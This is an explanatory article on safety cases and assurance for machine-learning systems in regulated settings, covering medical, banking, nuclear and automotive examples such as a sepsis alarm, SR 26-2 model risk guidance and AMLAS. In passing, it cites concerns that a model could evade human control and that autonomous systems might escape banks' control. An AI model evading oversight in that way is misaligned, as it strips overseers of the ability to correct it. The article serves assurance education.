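# Safety cases and model-based assurance for machine learning in regulated settings

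## What is being assured, and who answers for it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating context. The operating context is the purpose, users, population and conditions that the claim covers. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power wrote safety cases long before anyone wrote one about machine learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks and go into many products, were only beginning to use safety cases, and that their suitability for these models was disputed.

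Assurance is the work of giving others justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as being acceptably safe, and writing a safety case is one way to do it. For machine learning, people disagree about what this work should focus on. Model-based assurance treats the trained model as the thing to be tested, validated, approved and answered for. Evidence-based assurance focuses instead on an argued body of evidence about development and behaviour, and the safety case is its fullest form. The choice matters most where a system can injure people or determine their treatment or credit, because somebody has to answer for the result.

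### From training data to a working alarm

Most software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, a team instead collects examples and runs a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs score well enough on some measure. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, distinguishes three kinds of training. Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the expected answer, unsupervised learning uses examples without labels, and reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns more reward, which is given for good results. Teams use validation data, often a sample of the training data, to check progress during training, and completely independent test data to judge the outcome.

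Teams tend to choose machine learning when nobody can write down the correct output for every input. The training data then serves as the specification, as Adelard points out, and it will probably differ in places from what the designers intended. Much of the difficulty of assuring a trained model arises because a reviewer can't trace a requirement to the code that meets it, as they can with ordinary software.

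The trained model consists of learned parameters and the code that uses them to turn inputs into outputs. Training usually stops before release, so the parameters are fixed. Some systems keep learning in use, but their assurance would have to cover every change they might make to themselves, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases.

A model is only useful as part of a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no clear, consistent distinction between the two. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For safety purposes, the deployed system has to be defined more broadly, as the trained model together with its software, hardware, users,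 procedures and operating context.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and delay in treating it can kill. Suppose a company trains a model to predict sepsis, using past records of adult patients from several hospitals, labeled with who developed it and when. The model takes a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results and returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. A hospital that supplied none of the records buys the model. Once an hour, the hospital's software runs it on every adult on the general wards and sends an alert to a nurse's phone if the number passes a threshold that the hospital chose. The nurse examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor.

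The trained model here is only the part that turns measurements into a number. The deployed system also includes the record system, the threshold, the phones, the nurses and any hospital instructions for handling two alerts at once. The system's operating context is adults on that hospital's general wards, so no claim about it covers children or intensive care. Even if the model estimates risk very well, the alarm could fail because laboratory results reach the records four hours late, or because nurses have got used to swiping alerts away. A mediocre model, though, might do little harm on a ward where routine checks catch the patients it misses.

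### Who has to justify what, and to whom

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Because confidence can be misplaced, someone else must be able to inspect those grounds. How much confidence is sufficient depends on who needs convincing, which depends on how accountability is assigned.

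Much of the writing on AI accountability, including *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024), starts from a 2007 definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that use large language models, adds the standards against which the forum judges. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) argues that much of today's AI fails the definition because nobody can question it, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. Holding a trained model to account can therefore only mean holding a person or organisation to account for it.

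The sepsis alarm involves several such relationships. Under medical-device law, the company must justify its product to the regulator and can lose the right to sell it. The hospital must justify its threshold, staffing and instructions to health inspectors, and perhaps to a court if a patient dies. Liability, which *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats as the legal part of accountability, may fall on the company or the hospital. The nurse answers to the hospital. Adelard warns that organisations often put a human "in the loop" as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors they may have had no good way of noticing.

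The distinction between model and system can determine who is held responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system's developer rather than the underlying model because system-level components had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. This remedy applied only to the service, and the personal data may well have stayed in the model's parameters.

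### What makes a setting regulated and high-risk

A setting is regulated when the law gives an outside body a say in whether a product may be sold or used, and specifies what the product's supplier or user must show. Medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants are familiar examples. "High-risk" is a narrower legal label, and the European Union's AI Act defines it in the most detail.

An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The first is that it is a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo conformity assessment by a third party. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The second is that its use appears on a separate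 list, which covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Legislators have since postponed the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The sepsis alarm would very probably qualify. It is a medical device if the company sells it as standalone software. If a manufacturer builds it into a bedside monitor, it is a safety component, because the European Commission counts detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as a safety function. The Commission's list of possible failures also fits the alarm closely: false negatives, false positives, late outputs, and changes in performance over time (drift).

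A component can qualify as a safety component even if safety is not its purpose. In the Commission's example, AI that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide or fire. AI that only schedules the heating is not one if its failure would just mean a cold house or a bigger bill. So even this legal test cannot be applied to a model without considering the appliance around it.

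British nuclear regulation requires site operators to demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard thinks an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, but that using one could still be acceptable if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable.

### The two positions

The case for model-based assurance begins with the trained model as a definite object: a reviewer can fix the version, test it on data its makers never used, compare it with its predecessor and reject it. If forty hospitals use the same model, they all get its faults, so one thorough examination at the source may be worth more than forty hurried ones. Some dangers also depend little on where a model is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "upstream" safety for questions of this kind, such as whether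 a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject the general view that safety resides in the model but grant exceptions, among them AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also see the view's appeal, since it would make it fairly clear who was accountable. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), holds that some safety measures belong at the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful.

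The case for evidence-based assurance begins with the harm a system could do in a particular setting. McDermid and colleagues imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so its force must be limited. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way of disabling the robot's autonomy before they start work. Examining the robot's model would not reveal which protection to build. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, go further and argue that a system can be safe without any assurance of the AI inside it. If radar and simple rules handle a car's collision avoidance, mistakes by the AI in its adaptive cruise control can make the car less reliable without making it unsafe. On this view, an organisation should answer for an argument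 about the use that sets out what could go wrong, what prevents it, and what evidence shows that the prevention works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want regulation to target the deployed system for much the same reason. The drawback is that responsibility spreads over several parties, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that, for misuse at least, nobody yet has a good understanding of how to divide it.

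From here on, "model-based assurance" always means assurance of the trained model, but safety engineers also use "model-based" in other ways. Often the model is a formal description of a design. *ACCESS* (2024) discusses "model-based assurance cases", which software can check for well-formedness and partly generate. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) presents a "model-based safety analysis" that works from diagrams of an automated vehicle in SysML, an engineering notation. Elsewhere the model is a system's picture of its surroundings. In *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), it is the picture that a self-driving car's perception system builds.

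### Two questions in one

The positions differ on whether the claim is about the trained model or the deployed system, and on whether a reviewer gets a test result or checklist rather than an argued body of evidence. There are real examples of all four combinations.

OpenAI's 2024 release of its reasoning model o1 is an example of a model judged by test results. The company published scores, findings from experts who had tried to break the model, and a rating of low or medium risk in each category of its own framework. Field testing under ARIA, an evaluation framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, instead takes place in conditions that represent operational use, though usually controlled ones.

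*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a model, the machine-learning component that recognises pedestrians in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The case includes 34 pieces of evidence and covers a deliberately minimal set of driving conditions. The component's requirements, however, come from the braking system around it. The "inability" argument that McDermid and colleagues describe is more purely about a model, because it needs no particular system. It aims to show that a general-purpose model could not cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. For whole systems, Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases as part of a 2023 British project that tried out nuclear uses of AI in a regulatory sandbox, a trial setting.

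| | Reviewer gets a test result or checklist | Reviewer gets an argued body of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim about the trained model** | OpenAI's evaluations of o1, as McDermid and colleagues describe them | Safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition, by Borg and colleagues |
| **Claim about the deployed system** | Field testing under the ARIA framework | Example cases for nuclear uses of AI, by Adelard |

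People who disagree about assurance often compare a model's test scores with a safety case for a whole system. These differ in both what is being assured and how the claim is supported, so it is hard to tell whether critics think the claim is about the wrong thing or has too little support.

All four are open to the company and the hospital behind the sepsis alarm. The company could report how well the model separates septic patients from others in held-out records. It could also argue, with evidence about who is in the training data and who is missing, that those results will carry over to adults on general wards elsewhere. The hospital could run the alarm on two wards for three months and count missed cases and false alerts. Or the two could write a safety case for the whole alarm, including the nurses and procedures. The company can do the first two without visiting the hospital. A ward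 trial or a safety case for the whole alarm needs the hospital's staff and data, and the hospital would have to endorse the result.

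## Assurance centred on the trained model

The company behind the sepsis alarm can do a lot to assure its trained model before any hospital buys it. It fixes a version, tests it on records kept out of training and then on records from elsewhere, and looks for inputs and groups of patients on which the model does badly. If the model is small enough, the company may also prove some of its properties. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) calls this stage model verification and places it between training and building the model into a system. If the model fails, the company collects more data or trains it again.

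### Fixing a version and testing it

A reviewer first needs to know which model the results are about. The company saves the parameters, the code that runs them and the code that prepares the inputs, and gives the bundle a version number. It can also compute a cryptographic hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single parameter. The input code belongs in the bundle because the same parameters will give different outputs if, for example, the software starts passing temperatures in Fahrenheit to a model that expects Celsius.

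The basic test is to run the frozen model on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. For the sepsis model, the company should hold out whole patients rather than single hours, because a patient's readings at two o'clock look much like those at three. Ashmore and colleagues note that the test set can also include cases chosen to probe a particular weakness. Patients with a fever after surgery, which can look like sepsis, would be an obvious choice.

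Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, give the results of such a test for a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. They ran it on 246 test images:

| True state of the weld | Model: no defect | Model: cracking | Model: porosity | Model: lack of penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 72 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Cracking | 2 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
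| Porosity (gas pockets) | 7 | 0 | 37 | 1 |
| Lack of penetration (weld metal does not reach the full depth of the joint) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The model classified 231 images correctly (94%), but it identified only 37 of the 45 porous welds and classified nine defective welds as sound. It identified all 60 cases of lack of penetration, though it could still miss others. Di Francesco and colleagues treat each error rate as uncertain and start by assuming the four answers are equally likely, so they put the expected success rate for this defect at about 95%.

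Held-out records usually come from the same places as the training records, so they reflect the same clinical practices. Suppose doctors at the original hospitals order a lactate test mainly when they already suspect sepsis. The model may learn to treat the presence of a lactate result, whatever its value, as a warning sign. It would then perform well on held-out patients from those hospitals and badly at a hospital that tests everyone. External data, from a hospital that contributed nothing to training, can reveal this problem.

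Robustness tests deliberately change the inputs. The company might delete a laboratory result, delay it by four hours or add a realistic measurement error to the blood pressure, then count how many patients cross the alert threshold as a result. Subgroup tests break the results down by age, sex, ethnicity or ward. A model that catches 170 of 200 septic patients (85%) might catch 146 of the 160 patients under eighty (91%) but only 24 of the 40 who are eighty or older (60%). A reviewer would want to know about this difference before the alarm was used on a geriatric ward.

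### Proving a property of a small network

Each of these tests checks a finite number of inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, which may be infinite.

Take a toy sepsis model with two inputs, the patient's lactate level $x$ and blood pressure $p$. Both are on a scale where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The network has two hidden units and one output score:

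$$a = \max(0,\ x - p - 1), \qquad b = \max(0,\ x + p), \qquad s = a - b$$

The alarm sounds if $s$ is above 2.5. The property to prove is that it sounds for every patient with lactate between 2 and 3 and blood pressure between −3 and −2.

A method that needs little computation passes these ranges through the network. Over the whole set, $a$ lies between 3 and 5 and $b$ lies between 0 and 1, so $s$ must lie between 2 and 5. This result is inconclusive because 2 is below the threshold. The lower bound of 2 requires $a$ to be at its lowest while $b$ is at its highest, which no actual patient can produce.

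A more exact method splits the problem according to whether $x + p$ is positive. If it is, the score simplifies to $-2p - 1$, which is at least 3 because $p$ is at most −2. If it isn't, $b$ is zero and the score is $x - p - 1$, which is also at least 3. So the alarm sounds for all of the infinitely many patients in the set, whether or not they are ever tested.

Splitting makes large networks hard to verify. Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so 300 units could in principle produce $2^{300}$ cases. Practical tools avoid most of the splits by using quickly computed bounds to find units for which only one case is possible, as with $a$ here.

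A set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has long served as a test case. Each has 300 hidden units and scores five possible instructions, one of which is "clear of conflict". One property requires that a network never choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and both aircraft are flying above a stated speed. In 2017 Guy Katz and his co-authors at Stanford used a solver called Reluplex to prove this for 42 of the networks.

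By the mid-2020s, leading solvers such as α,β-CROWN could prove properties of some image classifiers with millions of parameters. At that size the property is usually much narrower, typically that no change to the pixels below a fixed size will alter the model's answer for one particular image. Each new image needs a new proof. Large language models have billions of parameters or more.

A proof is also only as useful as the property it proves. Since nobody can write down the right output for every input, teams can usually state formal properties for only a small part of what the model should do. The proof about the toy alarm would still hold if the blood-pressure cuff were broken, because it doesn't depend on the readings being correct.

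### How banks manage model risk

Banks have the most developed practice of listing, testing and approving models and assigning each one to somebody. Their models estimate who will default on a loan, how much a portfolio could lose and which payments look like fraud. Supervisors took a closer interest in these models after the 2008 financial crisis. In its review of the crisis, cited by Di Francesco and colleagues, the Bank of England partly blamed misplaced trust in sophisticated models that handled rare, extreme events badly.

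For fifteen years the main US text was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), as SR 26-2 is titled, defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex" and also covered methods based on mathematical theories.

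Model risk, in the new guidance, is the potential for adverse financial consequences from a model, including from decisions that people make on the basis of its output. The regulators separate several things that affect it:

- Inherent risk comes from the model itself: its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
- Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, which a bank can often measure by the size of the portfolio.
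- Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't.
- Materiality combines exposure and purpose, and determines how much scrutiny the model deserves.

A complicated model that predicts how many customers will open a marketing email may have high inherent risk, but little depends on it, so the bank might just list it and check now and then whether anyone has started to use it for something important. A much simpler model that sets the reserves for a $20 billion mortgage book would need far more work.

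That work centres on model validation, a critical review of whether the model performs as expected and what its limits are. (Machine-learning teams also use "validation" for a different step, done during training.) Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs an unvalidated model, the regulators suggest telling the people affected about the model's limitations and restricting or closely monitoring its use. Validation has three components.

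A review of conceptual soundness examines the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. For a credit model, a validator might ask why the developers left out data from the last recession. The regulators accept that theory may be little help with some models, and that comparing a model with others or using tools to interpret it may be more practical.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 should have defaulted. If 340 did, the bank has to consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

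Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. A model that predicted defaults well when interest rates were low may not do so after rates rise.

The people who review a bank's model need to be able to provide what regulators call "effective challenge" to the people who built it. This requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but can't delay the launch would lack that standing.

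Banks also keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing, which lets them look for risks that a review of one model would miss. For example, six models might each pass validation but all depend on the same house-price forecast, so one bad forecast would damage all six sets of decisions.

Models from outside suppliers are harder to validate because the supplier may withhold the code, the data or the method. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators say the same principles still apply. The bank should understand how the supplier designed the model and what data went into it, monitor its results, and justify any adjustments it makes for its own business. In practice, a bank that can't inspect the model probably has to rely on outcomes analysis, which is slow when loans take years to go bad. In September 2026 the agencies asked for comments on proposed guidance about suppliers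 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### What the new guidance leaves open

SR 26-2 is not binding. A bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

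The 2026 text is also looser than the one it replaced. In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks to keep an inventory of their models and review each one at least once a year, and said that validators should generally be staff with no stake in the result. The 2026 text sets no review interval, describes the inventory as common industry practice, and says that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank is organised. This could spare banks a lot of pointless work on trivial models, but it also gives examiners fewer specific provisions to cite when a bank has neglected an important one.

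The largest gap is generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The regulators excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models, such as one that scores loan applications, stay in scope. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a July note from the consultancy, still described the request as planned, and the agencies appear not to have issued it by early December.

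By June, examiners were asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that three top US regulators were asking banks about advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

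On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. Under the framework, a bank may classify the risk of such a system by the consequences of failure, the system's power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. An agent that simple might not count as a model under the April definition.

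Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework, too, sets no requirements for banks. The law firm adds that some principles of model risk management may still help, but banks may have to adapt them for systems that give different answers to the same question or that a supplier updates continuously. Both traits make it harder to test one fixed model and rely on the result.

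Britain has kept AI within its general approach to models. The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement *SS1/23* (2023) applies to banks and similar firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit model risk. According to Di Francesco and colleagues, it makes the board accountable for the bank's models. It also sets supervisory expectations, whereas the US text offers principles that a bank can decline to follow. Since April 2026, these firms have also had to assess their stress-testing models against SS1/23, according to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*.

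In October 2025 the PRA met 21 firms to discuss how its principles apply to AI and machine learning (PRA, 2025). Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials, told the Chancellor in a letter that most participants at a separate set of AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules. This is some evidence that the principles can cover newer systems, though the firms had an obvious interest in avoiding more rules.

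### Why a definite object helps

Banking practice shows a strength of model-based assurance. A validator's finding refers to one version of a model, so the developers can't answer criticism by describing a version they plan to build. If they change the parameters, everyone can tell that the old results belong to a different model.

The tests can also be repeated. Someone who doubts the weld results could run the same network on the same 246 images and should get the same table. Repeating a three-month trial on a hospital ward is much harder, because the patients, staff and season will have changed.

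Fixed tests also allow comparison between models. A bank can run its current credit model and a proposed replacement on the same past loans to see which predicts defaults better. A regulator can compare models from several suppliers in a similar way, provided that none of them trained on the test data. Two safety cases for different hospitals are much harder to rank, since they may rely on different arguments and evidence.

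An inventory can also make ownership clear by listing who built each model, who validated it and who approved its use, so there is somebody to ask when the model fails. This is an advantage over arrangements in which many people contribute to a system but nobody is in charge of it. But it works best inside one organisation. A bank's inventory can list the employee who manages a supplier's model, but that employee may have no way to correct the model.

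Banks also define harm too narrowly for a hospital's needs. The regulators' examples of model risk are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed financial or risk-management decisions. A person wrongly refused a mortgage also suffers a loss, but it would count mainly if it led to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business for the bank.

### When a sound model is still risky

Regulators define model risk to include much more than the model itself. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies warn that a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs "can exhibit high model risk if it is misapplied or misused". They add that similar models at two banks may carry different risks. Exposure and purpose are facts about the bank's business, and a validator can't discover them by studying the model's parameters.

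Suppose a bank validates a model that estimates defaults on car loans, and a manager later uses it to price mortgages. The model hasn't changed, and it still performs as well on car loans, but the regulators advise a bank in this position to consider further analysis of the new use and to review its controls. The validation therefore covers the model only for a stated purpose, which makes it closer to a claim about a deployed system than the word "model" suggests.

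The weld classifier shows how much this can matter. Di Francesco and colleagues define model risk as the expected cost of using a model, with the cost of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A model whose outputs nobody uses therefore poses no risk beyond what it cost to develop. They compared three arrangements: a human inspector checks every image, the model decides alone, or the model decides except when it suspects cracks or lack of penetration, in which case it sends the image to the inspector. To set a hard benchmark for the model, they assumed the inspector never makes a mistake, which they admit is unrealistic.

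Under their assumptions, a missed crack costs five times as much as missed porosity. The two cracks that the model missed would therefore cost more than the seven porous welds it passed as sound, even though there were fewer of them. The cheapest approach also depends on which defects occur and how often. The mixed approach would be cheapest once more than 82.4% of welds had no defect if all the defects were porosity, or more than 87.2% if they were all cracks. On a site where 85% of welds are sound, whether a network with these test results is worth using could therefore depend on which defect the welders tend to produce.

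A bank can make this sort of calculation because it usually controls both the model and the decision, and it knows what its mistakes cost. The sepsis company controls only the model. The hospital chooses the threshold and the staffing after the sale, and may never tell the company what it chose.

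## How a safety case for a machine-learning system is built

A safety case for the sepsis alarm would have to cover the hospital's threshold and staffing as well as the company's model, and explain why the evidence about all three shows that the alarm is acceptably safe. Engineers have been writing such arguments for about sixty years.

### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Other industries followed after disasters of their own. In 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The main one, according to the government's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990), was that the operator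 would keep primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would continuously review. New regulations put some of Cullen's principal recommendations into law in 1992 (Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

Cullen also wanted the law to set goals instead of prescribing measures, according to *The lifecycle approach to hazard management*, a conference paper from BP. A prescriptive rule might require a fire wall of a certain thickness beside the control room. An operator who built the wall would comply even if an explosion could knock it down. A goal-setting rule might require that the crew can survive a fire or explosion long enough to escape. The operator would then choose the protection and have to show that it is good enough.

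Habli and colleagues explain that regulators use safety cases because developers and operators know best how to reach a safety goal, and because detailed rules fall behind in industries that change quickly. Machine learning is one such field. But judging an argument takes an inspector more expertise and time than checking a rule by, for example, measuring a wall, and a safety case can become mere paperwork if nobody challenges it.

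### Two ways to draw the argument

Authors can write a safety case in ordinary prose, but a reader may struggle to find which evidence supports which claim. Many teams therefore draw the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for this purpose in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements, shown here with examples from the sepsis alarm:

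| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The model meets its safety requirements |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How lower claims support a higher one | Argue over each identified hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Report of tests on last year's ward records |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that defines or limits a claim | Adults on general wards |
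| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported | Nurses carry their phones throughout a shift |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Sepsis doctors agreed the two-hour target |

An arrow with a solid head means "supported by", and an arrow with a hollow head means "in the context of". Context attached to a claim also applies to everything beneath it, so there is no need to repeat "adults on general wards" in every box. A claim may support several others, but it can't support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond under a claim means that part of the argument is undeveloped.

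*Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes Adelard's simpler notation, which has three elements. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. An argument explains how the claims or evidence below a claim support it, much like a strategy in GSN. Evidence is a reference to something like a test report, usually with a summary. Adelard lets authors omit the argument if their audience will find the step obvious, and put definitions and scope in the text of the claim.

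The choice of notation probably matters less than the claims and evidence it presents. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using GSN doesn't establish that an argument is true. For example, GSN uses the same circle for a test report covering forty patients as for one covering forty thousand.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Neither notation specifies what evidence a team should collect about a trained model. York's method for this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, each with a GSN template for the team to fill in. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a component that detects stop signs for a self-driving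 car.

Stage 1 sets the scope. The team uses a hazard analysis of the whole car to work out what the component must do to keep the car safe. Here, it must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The team also describes the component, the car and its surroundings. The requirements and descriptions define the top claim, that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the stated environment. The argument depends on the hazard analysis being right, which the safety case for the whole car has to support separately.

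Stage 2 turns the requirements into machine-learning safety requirements, stated as measures of a model's performance and robustness. It also supports the claim that these faithfully represent the originals. Paterson and colleagues set a minimum mean average precision of 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, sign damage, and partial obstruction. This score combines how many of the real signs the model finds with how many of its detections are correct.

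This translation can easily go wrong. A detector that found 90% of stop signs, never found the rest and made no false detections would have an average precision of 0.90, yet it would miss twice as many signs as the original requirement allows. The team therefore has to show that any model passing the new test would also meet the original requirements. It can ask experts to review the translation, or simulate a car whose detector barely meets the new requirements.

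Stage 3 produces requirements for the data, a log of how the team collected and prepared it, and separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. The claim is that the data is good enough to build and test the model. Paterson and colleagues divide this claim into relevance to the operating environment, completeness, accuracy and balance between types of road sign. In their example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't use. It also adds artificial images because too few show heavy rain. Covering every condition is harder because the listed levels of rain, fog, glare and other factors allow 1,728 combinations, although some may never occur.

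Stage 4 produces the model, a log of the developers' decisions and the results of internal tests. These support the claim that the developers chose a suitable type of model and trained it properly. If several versions pass, the team decides whether to prioritize missing fewer signs or making fewer false detections, and records its reasons.

In stage 5, people independent of the developers verify the model on data that the developers haven't seen. They include difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light, and may add formal proofs. Their results and their justification for the test data support the claim that the model meets its requirements on new inputs. In the example, the detector fails once the fog passes 0.5 on an artificial scale, so the team has to argue that the car won't meet thicker fog in normal operation.

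In stage 6, deployment, the team logs its assumptions about the hardware, software and expected inputs, checks the real platform against that log, and runs integration tests. This evidence supports the claim that the component still meets its original requirements inside the car. In the example, the car's computer has to store the model's parameters less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. Monitoring in use is also part of the argument. When a team applied AMLAS to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had missed: the tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to return to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

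### What AMLAS achieved with sepsis treatment

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, an experimental reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for patients with sepsis. Doctors don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis, which makes it hard to write a requirement for the right dose. The researchers instead defined four decisions they considered clearly hazardous, such as giving little or no fluid and no drugs to a patient with very low blood pressure. They then retrained the system with a penalty for each.

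Clinicians had made one of the four decisions at 2.2% of the points in the records. The original system recommended one at 2.0% of the points and the retrained system at 1.9%. This improvement is small, and it was measured on the training data, using the same four scenarios that the penalties targeted. It shows that the model learned to follow the constraints somewhat better, but a stage 5 claim would need results from patients who were not in the training data.

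AMLAS also has a deliberately narrow scope. It mainly covers models trained by supervised learning before release, although *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning. It covers only the machine-learning component, but many dangers arise outside that component. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that methods of this type don't fully address how clinicians and AI work together, which is a serious gap for an alarm that depends on nurses.

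### A safety case for the sepsis alarm

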